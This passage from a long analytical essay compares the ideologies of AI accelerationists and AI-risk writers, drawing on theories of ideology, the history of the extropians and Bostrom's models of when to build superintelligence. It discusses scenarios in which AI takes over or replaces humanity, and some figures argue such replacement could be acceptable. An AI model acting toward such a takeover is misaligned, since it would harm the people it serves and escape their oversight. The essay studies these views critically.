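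Converse found more constraint among candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 than in a sample of the electorate. On a scale where 0 means no relation between two opinions and 1 means a perfect one, the average for pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. One man he describes called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists were for the working man, but wanted to leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse thought observers were very likely to be wrong if they assumed that followers connect their beliefs as their leaders do. Torres relies mainly on what philosophers and founders have written, which is good evidence of their own beliefs but weaker evidence of their followers' beliefs. For example, an engineer with "e/acc" in his profile may never have heard of the Kardashev scale.

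### Core beliefs and common programmes

Counting predictions gives every belief equal weight, but some beliefs matter more to a person than others. In Converse's example, someone loves a political party and strongly favours one of its policies. If the party turns against the policy, she may change her mind about the policy or about the party. Whichever view she keeps is more central to her beliefs.

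Freeden bases his theory of ideologies on differences of this kind. As the historian Edmund Neill explains it in *Political Ideologies*, every major ideology has core concepts that it can't do without, adjacent concepts that matter less and peripheral ones that matter least. Equality and community are almost always at the core of socialism. The idea that society consists of classes has often been important to socialists but is less essential, and only some of them care about economic efficiency.

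The arrangement also affects what the concepts mean. "Equality" might mean that everyone has the same opportunities or that everyone ends up with the same amount, and the concepts around it help determine which. Freeden (2018), in *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, similarly argues that combining liberty with the development of individuality leads to a very different politics from combining it with the unlimited accumulation of property. So finding the same words in two manifestos isn't enough to show that they share an ideology. Two people may both care most about the future of intelligence, but if one connects it with competition and the other with the welfare of conscious beings, they will disagree about a future in which machines replace us.

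Freeden's theory allows for disagreement inside an ideology. *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of his 1996 book on the subject, says the book accounts for the variety within ideologies, the boundaries between them and how hard those boundaries are to locate. Freeden notes that liberals have taken different paths for well over a century, depending on how much weight they gave to markets or to welfare.

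With this theory, we can better judge whether the disagreement about AI is small by asking whether fear of AI is at the core of a person's beliefs or near the edge. Two campaigners for AI regulation might both stop campaigning if someone convinced them that AI was safe. One would go back to working on pandemics for the sake of people in the distant future, so her fear of AI is peripheral. The other joined the campaign only because he was afraid for his children and would never think about the distant future again, so the fear is at the core of his political beliefs. A poll about AI wouldn't distinguish them, because they have the same opinion of AI and vote the same way.

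Freeden also holds that ideologies, unlike moral philosophies, compete to shape public policy. It is therefore natural to ask whether two groups have a common programme, meaning that they want governments, companies and other people to do broadly the same things. But groups with different beliefs can have a common programme, so by itself it shows only that they are allies. In 1631, for example, Catholic France agreed to pay Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs.

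### Three historical pairs

The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks belonged to one Russian party until it split in 1903, at first over who should count as a member. Both shared Marx's view that history is a struggle between classes. Knowing only that someone belonged to one of the two groups in 1917, you could have predicted that he wanted to end the private ownership of factories one day, but not whether he wanted to overthrow the Provisional Government that autumn. The Mensheviks had ministers in that government and thought Russia was not ready for socialism. The Bolsheviks overthrew it, and within a few years they were putting Mensheviks in prison.

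It seems fair to say that the Mensheviks and Bolsheviks were both Marxists but had opposed programmes. A factory owner had reason to fear both and might have seen little difference between them, while a Menshevik in a Bolshevik prison would have seen more. Freeden remarks that the name "Marxism" survived long after Marx and Engels's own contributions had given way to "entire competing schools of thought", so the name alone doesn't tell us which school someone belonged to.

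The Catholics and Protestants who fought the French wars of religion between 1562 and 1598 also shared an origin and many premises, including the Trinity, heaven and hell. Those shared premises helped make the wars so savage, because people who think a false belief can send someone to hell are more likely to kill their neighbours over what happens to the bread at Mass.

French Catholics and Protestants changed their political programmes more easily than their theology. After Catholics massacred thousands of Protestants in 1572, Protestant writers argued that subjects could resist a tyrannical king. When the Protestant Henry of Navarre became heir to the throne in 1584, Catholic writers took up many of the same arguments, and many Protestants began to defend hereditary monarchy. Sorting Frenchmen by their views on obeying kings would therefore give nearly opposite results in 1575 and 1585.

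Republicans and Democrats share only some of their origins, since the founders of the Republican Party in 1854 included former Whigs and anti-slavery Democrats. They belong together by the test of premises, as Brennan's peasant would notice, but not by the test of programme. The result of the test of constraint depends on which group we ask about. If we know only that a politician believes in liberal democracy, we can't predict her opinion on taxes, but her party is a good clue. Similarly, in the invented example, we could predict opinions on regulation from the camp but not from the bundle.

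Unlike the other two pairs, Republicans and Democrats also share a procedure for settling their disagreement, which is to hold an election and let the winner govern. The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had no procedure that both would accept once the Bolsheviks took power, and no vote could have settled what happens to the bread at Mass. None of Brennan's four assumptions is such a procedure, so Yudkowsky and Andreessen could accept all four and still have no agreed way to decide whether to build AGI. In that respect, their disagreement may be less like one between two parties in a democracy than Brennan's comparison suggests.

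### Ideology, worldview, movement and milieu

Some of the confusion comes from the word "ideology" itself. Ostrowski, in a book on the concept, writes that few others "carry as many and as diverse connotations", and begins by defining ideology as a worldview. Keeping the two apart is more useful. A worldview is a picture of what the world is like and what matters in it, and a person can hold one in isolation. An ideology includes at least part of a worldview, but also a set of ideas about what society should do, and it competes with other ideologies for support.

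A movement consists of people who act together for some purpose, though their reasons may be very different. Socialists and evangelical Christians, for example, have marched against the same war. An intellectual milieu is looser still, because its members read the same books, go to the same parties and know one another's arguments, but needn't agree about anything or want anything done.

These distinctions matter for TESCREAL because its letters don't all stand for the same kind of thing. In Brennan's list, transhumanism and longtermism are beliefs, while rationalism and effective altruism are communities. A person can hold a belief without having met anyone else who holds it, and can join a community without believing everything its members typically believe. If someone attends rationalist meetings, we know whom he talks to, but not what he believes about humanity's future in space.

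Marx and Engels used "ideology" in yet another sense. As Neill explains, they thought ideologies distort people's view of society and so help hide how capitalism exploits workers. In this sense, two doctrines that contradict each other could still belong to one ideology if both hid the same thing. White's complaint that effective altruism and e/acc are both a cover for greed is similar. Supporting that complaint requires evidence about who benefits from the two philosophies, not about how much their followers agree. Freeden rejects the idea that ideologies are essentially distortions. He sees them as more like maps, which help people find their way through politics and can clarify as much as they distort.

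Showing that two people belong to one milieu is usually easier than showing that they share an ideology. Before the First World War, Ludwig von Mises, who later argued that socialism could not work without market prices, attended the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's seminar in Vienna. So did Otto Bauer and Rudolf Hilferding, two of the leading Marxists of their generation. They knew the same books and argued about the same questions, so they belonged to one milieu. But no one could have guessed from a young man's attendance alone whether he would grow up to defend the market or try to replace it.

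## How far the two camps share transhumanist hopes and origins

Two people can sit in the same seminar and hope for opposite things, so it is safer to compare what the camps hope for before asking where they learned it. Torres describes their hope as a single dream of a posthuman civilisation spread across galaxies. That dream contains at least five claims:

1. People should use technology to change themselves radically, for example to live for centuries or to think far better than anyone can now.
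2. A mind that runs on a computer could be just as valuable as a biological one.
3. People or their descendants should settle space.
4. It would be good if far more people existed.
5. It would be acceptable for some other kind of being to replace humans.

Only the first two claims are distinctively transhumanist. A religious person may want to settle Mars and fill it with people while believing that God made the human body as it ought to be. The last claim even conflicts with what many transhumanists want, since anyone who hopes to live for a thousand years has a strong reason not to want to be replaced.

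### What six writers hope for

The table gives the views of two accelerationists, Yudkowsky and three longtermist philosophers. Andreessen's row is based on his manifesto and his June 2023 essay. Verdon's is based on the notes he published with bayeslord in 2022 and his December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). The other rows are based on the writers' books and essays, including passages that Torres quotes. "Silent" means that the writer doesn't address the question in those texts.

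| Writer | Radical enhancement | Non-biological minds | Space settlement | Very large population | Successors replacing humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Wants machines to extend people's abilities; silent on changing the body | Silent on digital people | Yes | Yes, 50 billion and then far more | Silent; expects machines to work for us |
| Verdon | Yes, including longer lives and bigger brains | Yes, and necessary for reaching the stars | Yes | Yes | No objection in principle |
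| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Puts people already alive first | Only if they inherit human values |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Yes | Yes | Only if conscious, at a minimum |
| Ord | Yes | Leaves room for them | Yes | Yes | Counts new moral agents as part of humanity |
| MacAskill | Discusses it as a way to keep science advancing | Thinks they might matter morally | Yes, if civilisation is good enough | Yes, if people's lives are good enough | Depends on the successors' values |

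Bostrom and Ord go furthest on enhancement. In passages that Torres quoted in Truthdig, Bostrom wrote that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might be an existential catastrophe, and Ord wrote that keeping humanity as it is for ever might "squander our legacy". Ord also shares Verdon's interest in the Kardashev scale. In an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he proposed a fourth type of civilisation, using the energy of the entire universe, about 4 × 10^46 watts.

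Verdon sometimes argues like a longtermist. He told Fridman that we should build a larger civilisation out of responsibility to the future humans it could support. That responsibility can't be derived from thermodynamics, so he must be relying on the moral idea that possible future people count, which is longtermists' starting point. His argument is some of the best evidence for Torres's view that the two camps want the same thing.

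Verdon still rejects happiness as a measure of progress. He thinks people who try to maximise good feelings may end up worrying about the pain of farmed shrimp or scrolling through TikTok endlessly. He prefers to measure progress by energy use, which he thinks is hard to cheat. But a country could raise its energy use by heating empty stadiums all year without making anyone better off.

The writers who fear AI disagree among themselves about population. MacAskill argues that if people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. But his argument doesn't depend on an enormous population at any one time. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he calculates that about eighty trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and its numbers stay roughly the same. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued for nearly the opposite of what Bostrom's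 calculation implies. He wrote that the universe is probably so large that every sort of person exists somewhere in it, and that people already living near us therefore have a stronger claim on our help than people not yet born.

Verdon is less enthusiastic than Yudkowsky about the transhumanist hope of escaping death. Yudkowsky thinks that if life is good and death is bad, that is still true when someone turns 80 or 800. Verdon told Fridman "I am for death". He wants people to live longer because the world takes longer to understand than it used to, but he says a king who never died would be a problem, and he thinks everything must die at some point to make room for something better adapted.

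Andreessen shares fewer of these hopes than the others. Under the transhumanist-sounding heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he recommends technical education, practical skills and teamwork in his manifesto. He also writes that technology "opens the space of what it can mean to be human", which could mean mind uploading or more free time. He doesn't mention digital people, but he may not dislike the idea, since an investor looking for allies has reasons to leave it out. Judging by what he wrote, he agrees with Bostrom mainly about space and population, and the couple with nine children agree with Bostrom about those too.

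### Whether anything may replace us

Verdon and bayeslord are unusually open about humans being replaced. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say that some members of e/acc, including Verdon, consider themselves "post-humanists". They think consciousness must move to something other than biological bodies to reach the stars, and that working on this directly is one of the best things anyone can do. They compare people who put human intelligence at the centre of their morality to astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

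In the interview, Fridman asked Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AI systems that have no tie to biology. He doubted that AI alone would defeat humans combined with AI. He argued that the market will domesticate AI, much as people turned wolves into dogs, because companies run the systems that people find useful. But he also said we will end up with whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. If that turned out to be machines without people, his theory would give him no reason to object.

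Zvi's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023) argues, much more harshly, that Verdon supports actions he thinks would probably kill everyone and would consider the result good. Several commenters called this unfair, pointing out that Verdon cares about consciousness, and one passed on a friend's argument that Verdon expects markets to keep AI friendly. Judging by the notes and the interview, the commenters are right about what Verdon expects, but Zvi is closer to the truth about what Verdon would accept, because someone with no loyalty to biological life can't object to a takeover merely because no humans survive it.

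Bostrom lists the replacement of humans by machines that aren't conscious among the possible existential catastrophes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Verdon and bayeslord don't want that either, but they see no need to worry about it. They think consciousness appears naturally once intelligence becomes large and complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones.

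They offer no evidence for this. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks the programs feel anything. One of Zvi's commenters argued in the idea's defence that evolution must have made us conscious because that was the shortest route to our abilities. That might be true of brains but not of computers, just as feathers help birds fly but aeroplanes don't need them. The same commenter admitted that happiness probably gives no great advantage. So even if conscious machines won the competition, they might be miserable, and Bostrom would not count a galaxy of miserable machines as a success.

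Yudkowsky thinks our successors need more than consciousness. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future whose rulers don't reliably inherit human values will contain "almost nothing of worth". His best example is successors who value pleasure and knowledge as we do but never get bored. They might find the single best experience and repeat it until the stars burned out. Although they would have kept nearly everything we care about, most of us would think something had gone badly wrong.

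This can sound like prejudice in favour of humans, an objection Yudkowsky anticipated. He doesn't object to a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they want a future with value in a broad sense that includes weird alien civilisations. They fear a superintelligence wouldn't produce one, because it might not be conscious and, even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Yudkowsky's notion of "human values" therefore includes our ability to care about creatures unlike ourselves.

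Yudkowsky's disagreement with Verdon is partly about facts. A commenter on Zvi's article quoted and, with some caveats, endorsed a prediction that AI systems of almost any design will care about other conscious minds and will raise any humans who ask to their own level. If this were true, Yudkowsky would have much less to fear. He rejects it because he accepts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. For example, a brilliant chemist can work on vaccines or on nerve gas, and making her more brilliant won't by itself change which she prefers.

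But Yudkowsky thinks he and Verdon disagree about more than the facts. According to Zvi, Yudkowsky doubted that they had much to debate, because they seemed to expect the same outcomes, which Yudkowsky thought terrible and Verdon thought good. To see whether their values conflict, we can ask what each would think of two futures, regardless of how likely he thinks they are.

In one possible future, conscious machines have settled the galaxy, no people are left, and the machines care about nothing that people cared about. Verdon, by his own principles, has reason to call this a success. Bostrom would need to know whether the machines' lives were good before judging it. Yudkowsky would think it close to worthless, even leaving aside the death of everyone he knows. In a second possible future, people stay on Earth permanently, healthy and contented, and never build such machines. Verdon would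 consider this a failure. Bostrom would too, at least in theory, because he classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky would surely prefer it to the first future.

So the two camps hope for the same best case, in which people transform themselves and carry what they value to the stars, but they rank the alternatives differently. They are like a couple who own a restaurant and both hope their daughter will one day run it and open ten more. If she can't, he wants a chain to buy the building, because it would still be full every night, while she would rather keep one small restaurant in the family. Someone could know them for years and not learn that they disagree until a chain made an offer.

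For that reason, I would call Verdon's and Yudkowsky's hopes rivals. Verdon and Bostrom are much closer, because both can accept conscious successors and they disagree mainly about whether competition will produce good ones. Longtermists therefore disagree among themselves, as the two camps do with each other, about whether they could accept the replacement of humans. MacAskill, for example, thinks that an AI takeover might not end civilisation, and that what matters is which civilisation carries on. The friend whose argument appeared under Zvi's article concluded more generally that if you want to maximise conscious well-being and don't think humans are special, you have no reason to insist on preserving humans. A longtermist who counts only well-being has to accept this, but others can reject it by holding that people have a right not to be killed or by doubting that maximising well-being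 is all that matters.

Some people have begun to advocate replacement openly. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. One speaker, Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Andreessen wants almost exactly the same thing, so on replacement he is closer to Carson than to Verdon, even though he and Carson disagree about regulation.

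### People who fear AI without these hopes

Some of the most prominent people who warn about AI don't seem to want a posthuman future. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At a conference in August 2025 he said that living for ever would be a big mistake, and asked whether people wanted a world run by "200-year-old white men". He has also warned that humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

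Bengio says he changed his mind about AI largely out of fear for his children and grandson. He now wants to build AI that answers scientific questions and has no goals of its own, which someone who hoped AI would replace humanity would be unlikely to want. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the standard textbook on AI, is sceptical about merging with machines. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI, he remarked that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they may have made a mistake.

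Russell does have links to the TESCREAL bundle. His research centre has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and he has advised organisations that work on existential risk. He might count as a TESCREAList by Torres's looser test, which requires only a link to more than one of the ideologies. But grants from effective altruists are poor evidence that he wants to upload his mind, and his own book strongly suggests that he doesn't want a chip in his brain.

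In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. So did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, also signed.

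Bannon is especially hard to fit into the bundle. His programme, *War Room*, has a transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose job is to attack transhumanism. Allen has also written a book about what he calls its war against humanity. He would agree with Torres about much of what transhumanists want. Someone who regards transhumanism as an assault on God's creation can fear superintelligence because of what its makers hope for, rather than because it might keep those hopes from coming true.

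The institute kept its statement short enough for people with very different reasons to agree to it, so a signature is little evidence of why someone signed. The institute is closer to the bundle than the signatories are. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, has spent years funding research on existential risk, and the institute's concerns overlap heavily with Bostrom's. A critic could reasonably say that people from the bundle organised the statement, but that doesn't mean they share an ideology with signatories such as Bannon or a Franciscan friar.

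Torres's comparison of hopes holds for Verdon, Bostrom and Ord, and for Yudkowsky if we consider only the best case. It doesn't hold for doomers in general.

We would need a survey to know how common transhumanist hopes are among safety researchers as a whole. Zvi cites surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles accepted the position he attributes to Verdon, their founder. He does not give the question's wording or the number of respondents. The figure covers only accelerationists and, if right, suggests that most of them disagree with that position.

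Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a regular survey of effective altruists, which drew more than 3,000 responses in 2022. Its questions about which causes people favour don't measure transhumanism. A respondent who puts AI first might hope for a galaxy of digital minds, or she might want her children to reach old age. Neither this survey nor the ones Zvi cites show how many safety researchers are transhumanists.

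Researchers could easily test Torres's claim by surveying people who work on AI safety and followers of e/acc. In 2020 a large survey of professional philosophers asked whether someone who replaced their brain with a digital copy would survive. About 27 per cent leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. Researchers could put the same question to both groups, along with questions about living for centuries and about replacement. Until someone does, the evidence comes from a handful of famous writers, and the thousands of people they are taken to represent may not agree with them.

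### From the extropians to the Singularity Institute

The shared history is easier to document than the shared hopes. It begins with the word "extropy". An encyclopedia article on WordDisk credits Tom Bell with coining it and the philosopher Max More with defining it in 1988. More used it to mean the intelligence, order and vitality of a living thing or organisation, and its drive to improve. It was a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, not a measurable quantity.

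More and Bell started a magazine called *Extropy*, and the movement around it later gained an institute and an email list. Its members discussed life extension, uploading and private alternatives to government. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager in the 1990s, and Bostrom also took part. In the early 1990s More listed five extropian principles, including "spontaneous order", Hayek's term for order that arises without anyone planning it.

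Torres thinks Andreessen also took an idea from the extropians. Max More later proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology must also count the harm of going without it. Torres describes Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder as an application of this principle. The two are similar, but Andreessen could have learned the idea from economists, who had been making the same point for decades. In the 1970s, for instance, Sam Peltzman argued that stricter drug regulation in the United States had harmed patients more than it helped them.

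Yudkowsky's early history supports Torres better. In 2000, when he was 20, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. According to Truthdig, its stated mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Yudkowsky has since written at length about his mistake in assuming that a mind much more intelligent than ours would discover what was right and do it, so the sooner someone built one the better. Within a few years he had given up that assumption and was working on how to make AI safe.

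He gave up little else. He still wanted people to live for a very long time, expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans, and hoped for a civilisation among the stars. Changing his mind about whether intelligence leads to goodness was enough to turn him from an accelerationist into the best-known opponent of accelerationism. If the two positions belonged to different ideologies, we would expect the move to require more. But one example can't show that everyone else would move as easily, and a single change of belief can sometimes be enough to change a person's ideology. Someone who stops believing in God, for example, may leave the Church while keeping nearly all of his moral views.

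Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a well-known Silicon Valley investor, connects the institute to the accelerationists' world. He began supporting it in the mid-2000s, eventually gave it more than a million dollars, and helped start its annual Singularity Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached him around the time of the 2010 summit, when they were founding DeepMind, and his fund became an early investor in the company. When Thiel first gave to the institute, it already took the dangers of AI seriously, but Yudkowsky still hoped to build a safe AI himself.

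Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. In a series of private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said that the Antichrist of our century would be a luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the type of person he meant. Thiel had long complained that technology was advancing too slowly, and Yudkowsky was now asking governments to halt the most important part of it. Their break is better evidence that the two camps have a common origin than that they still belong to one movement.

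Thiel also hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in June 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure. He paused for long enough that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He went on to criticise transhumanism from a Christian point of view for changing too little, saying that it transforms people's bodies but not their souls. The pause attracted a lot of attention, but a single pause in an interview is weak evidence of what he wants.

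### Nick Land, Hayek and the other ancestors of e/acc

Verdon's company, Extropic, is the most visible link between e/acc and the extropians. Verdon told Fridman that he founded it with colleagues who were frustrated with quantum computing, and that it designs computers inspired by thermodynamics. His remark about adding cosmism to accelerationism suggests that he knew of the name's association with the extropians, though a physicist working on entropy might choose it for its sound alone, and the word "extropic" had already appeared in a 1983 novel as the name of a scale in a kind of visual music.

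Older transhumanists recognised e/acc as similar to their own movement. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, by the cosmist Giulio Prisco, welcomes e/acc warmly, although Prisco thinks we will need new physics to explain life and consciousness. Torres quotes him as calling e/acc a new instance of a spirit that extropians and cosmists share. This shows that e/acc looks like transhumanism to a transhumanist, but it is weaker evidence of where e/acc came from, because people readily see their own ideas in someone else's.

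Verdon announced that e/acc was a "direct product" of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis. In the notes, he and bayeslord mention transhumanism only to reject it as too attached to the human form. Torres answers that most transhumanists have no such attachment, and the movement's history supports Torres. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines that would inherit the Earth as our descendants. Transhumanists were reading Moravec more than thirty years before Verdon called himself a post-humanist.

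Verdon and bayeslord do credit one thinker, Nick Land. They say in a footnote that he had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and drew on French theorists who had asked whether capitalism's opponents should speed it up instead of resisting it. He came to think of markets and technology as a single process that uses people to build the machines that will replace them. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He was not asking anyone to prevent this. Land later became an influential writer on the far right, and Torres describes him as a racist.

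Land's influence weakens one of Torres's arguments. Torres treats e/acc's phrase "technocapital singularity" as borrowed from singularitarianism. But Land used that exact phrase at the start of "Meltdown", and such unusual wording is good evidence that e/acc copied it from him. The word "singularity" may still connect Land to singularitarianism, since the novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized it among people interested in AI a year earlier, and Land read a lot of science fiction. Even then, e/acc would have inherited the idea through Land, not from Yudkowsky's circle.

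Verdon doesn't believe in a singularity in the strict sense. He told Fridman that he expects "one big exponential" and not a hyperbola. An exponential quantity such as 2^t keeps doubling but is finite on every date, whereas a hyperbolic one such as 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the date t approaches T. A believer in hyperbolic growth can therefore predict a year when human history breaks off, but Verdon's exponential doesn't single out any year.

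Land also differs from the transhumanists in what he hopes for. He had little interest in improving people, as More wanted to, or in saving them, as Yudkowsky wants to. Verdon took over Land's picture of capitalism but gave it a more cheerful ending, in which people merge with the machines and flourish. Torres is right that e/acc has transhumanist ancestry, but it also descends from Land's accelerationism, which the TESCREAL acronym leaves out.

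Andreessen changes Land's idea even more. He borrows Land's frightening name, the techno-capital machine, for something Hayek would have found familiar. He writes that this machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", a description Land would hardly have recognised.

Andreessen draws more on economists. His case for a bigger population is one Julian Simon made in 1981, years before the first issue of *Extropy*, and his arguments about jobs come from David Ricardo and Milton Friedman. The extropians admired some of the same economists, so he and they probably got some of their shared ideas from a common source.

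The exception is Kurzweil, a transhumanist whose work Andreessen does draw on. Andreessen cites his Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that each technological advance speeds up the next, and says that accelerationists should make sure it comes true. But Andreessen could cut both sentences about Kurzweil and still argue for growth, cheap energy and free markets, while he would have very little argument left without the economists.

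## Whether the disagreement over AI risk is a small one

Yudkowsky changed sides while keeping most of his hopes, which supports the fourth step in Torres's argument, that the disagreement about risk is small compared with what the camps share. But changing a single estimate can also reverse what someone wants governments to do, even if their values stay the same.

### Five years of delay, counted in lives

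Suppose we care only about people now alive and want as few of them as possible to die. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as someone built it, a five-year delay would result in 300 million avoidable deaths, or 3.75 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. The delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would result in 30 million avoidable deaths, and the threshold would fall to 0.375 points.

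The calculation depends on how much the delay lowers the risk, not on how high the risk is. Someone who is sure that AI will kill us, and that five more years of research won't help, gains nothing from a five-year delay, though she has strong reason to want a permanent ban. The table assumes that the delay halves the risk.

| Chance of extinction without a delay | Expected lives saved by halving it | Delay if AI would prevent all deaths? | Delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths? |
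|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400,000 | No | No |
| 1% | 40 million | No | Yes |
| 5% | 200 million | No | Yes |
| 10% | 400 million | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 2 billion | Yes | Yes |

Suppose three people expect AI to end death and agree about everything except the risk. The one who puts it at 10 per cent should vote with the one who puts it at 50 per cent and against the one who puts it at 5 per cent, even though the 5 and 10 per cent estimates are much closer together.

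Some of these assumptions favour speed. No technology would prevent every death on the day it arrived, if only because new treatments take years to test and distribute. Others favour delay. Five years of research might not halve the risk, and less careful developers might use the time to catch up. The example also leaves out other dangers, such as pandemics, that AI might help us survive.

The result changes again if we count years of life instead of lives. Suppose AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, so that each person it saved gained ten years, while the average person killed by extinction lost forty. People would then lose 3 billion years of life to a five-year delay and 320 billion to extinction, which puts the threshold at about 0.9 points. If AI stopped ageing, a person who died during the delay would lose as many years as a person who died in the extinction, and the threshold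 would go back to 3.75 points. So among those who count only people alive today, those who hope AI will stop ageing have more reason to hurry than those who hope only that it will cure diseases.

### "Astronomical Waste"

The hope for an enormous future population has the opposite effect. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparently overwhelming case for speed. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, we would lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second we delay settling them. If people could live as digital minds, we would lose about 10^29 lives a second.

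But Bostrom concludes that we should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a few years late wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by half a millionth of a percentage point. The threshold for people now alive was 3.75 points, over seven million times higher.

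For a longtermist, a future among the stars is the main reason to be patient, which counts against the idea that a shared vision makes the camps nearly the same. An accelerationist who wants that future for the same reason needs more than a low estimate of the risk to justify rejecting a delay. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. If the chance were one in a million and a five-year delay would halve it, Bostrom's reasoning would still favour the delay by a factor of a hundred.

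Verdon can avoid this conclusion by arguing that delay is itself an existential risk, and he does say stagnation is far more dangerous than growth. MacAskill also worries about stagnation. But five years without larger AI models would hardly be stagnation if the rest of science carried on.

### Bostrom's later case for moving sooner

At the end of the 2003 essay, Bostrom noted that a utilitarian who counts only existing people should give more weight to speed, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

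His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

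This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

A more realistic question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rates, we should launch at once if the risk is below about 19 per cent, wait about eight months if it is 20 per cent, and wait more than nine years if it is 50 per cent.

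I think this exaggerates the harm of a short wait. To get an average of 40 years left from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75 per cent, because most people now alive are far from old age. With a rate close to that, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade.

Bostrom also thinks a pause of months or a few years would improve safety more after the system is finished than before, because researchers will learn fastest once they can test it. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait.

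An accelerationist could have written much of this. Bostrom agrees that delay kills people, that life without AI isn't safe and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But unlike Andreessen, Bostrom doesn't dismiss the danger. In his models, waiting for years is best when the risk is high and safety work makes steady progress, and he favors slowing down at the stage when companies would most want to launch.

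He also says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The paper leaves out future generations, and when he posted it online, he stressed that an overall verdict would also depend on other important factors. Replying to critics there, he described concern for existing people as one possible part of a more complex ethical view.

Bostrom reaches one conclusion by counting everyone who could ever live and the other by counting people alive today. Neither depends on a new estimate of the risk, so the two camps could agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

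### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that writes to people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) covers the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

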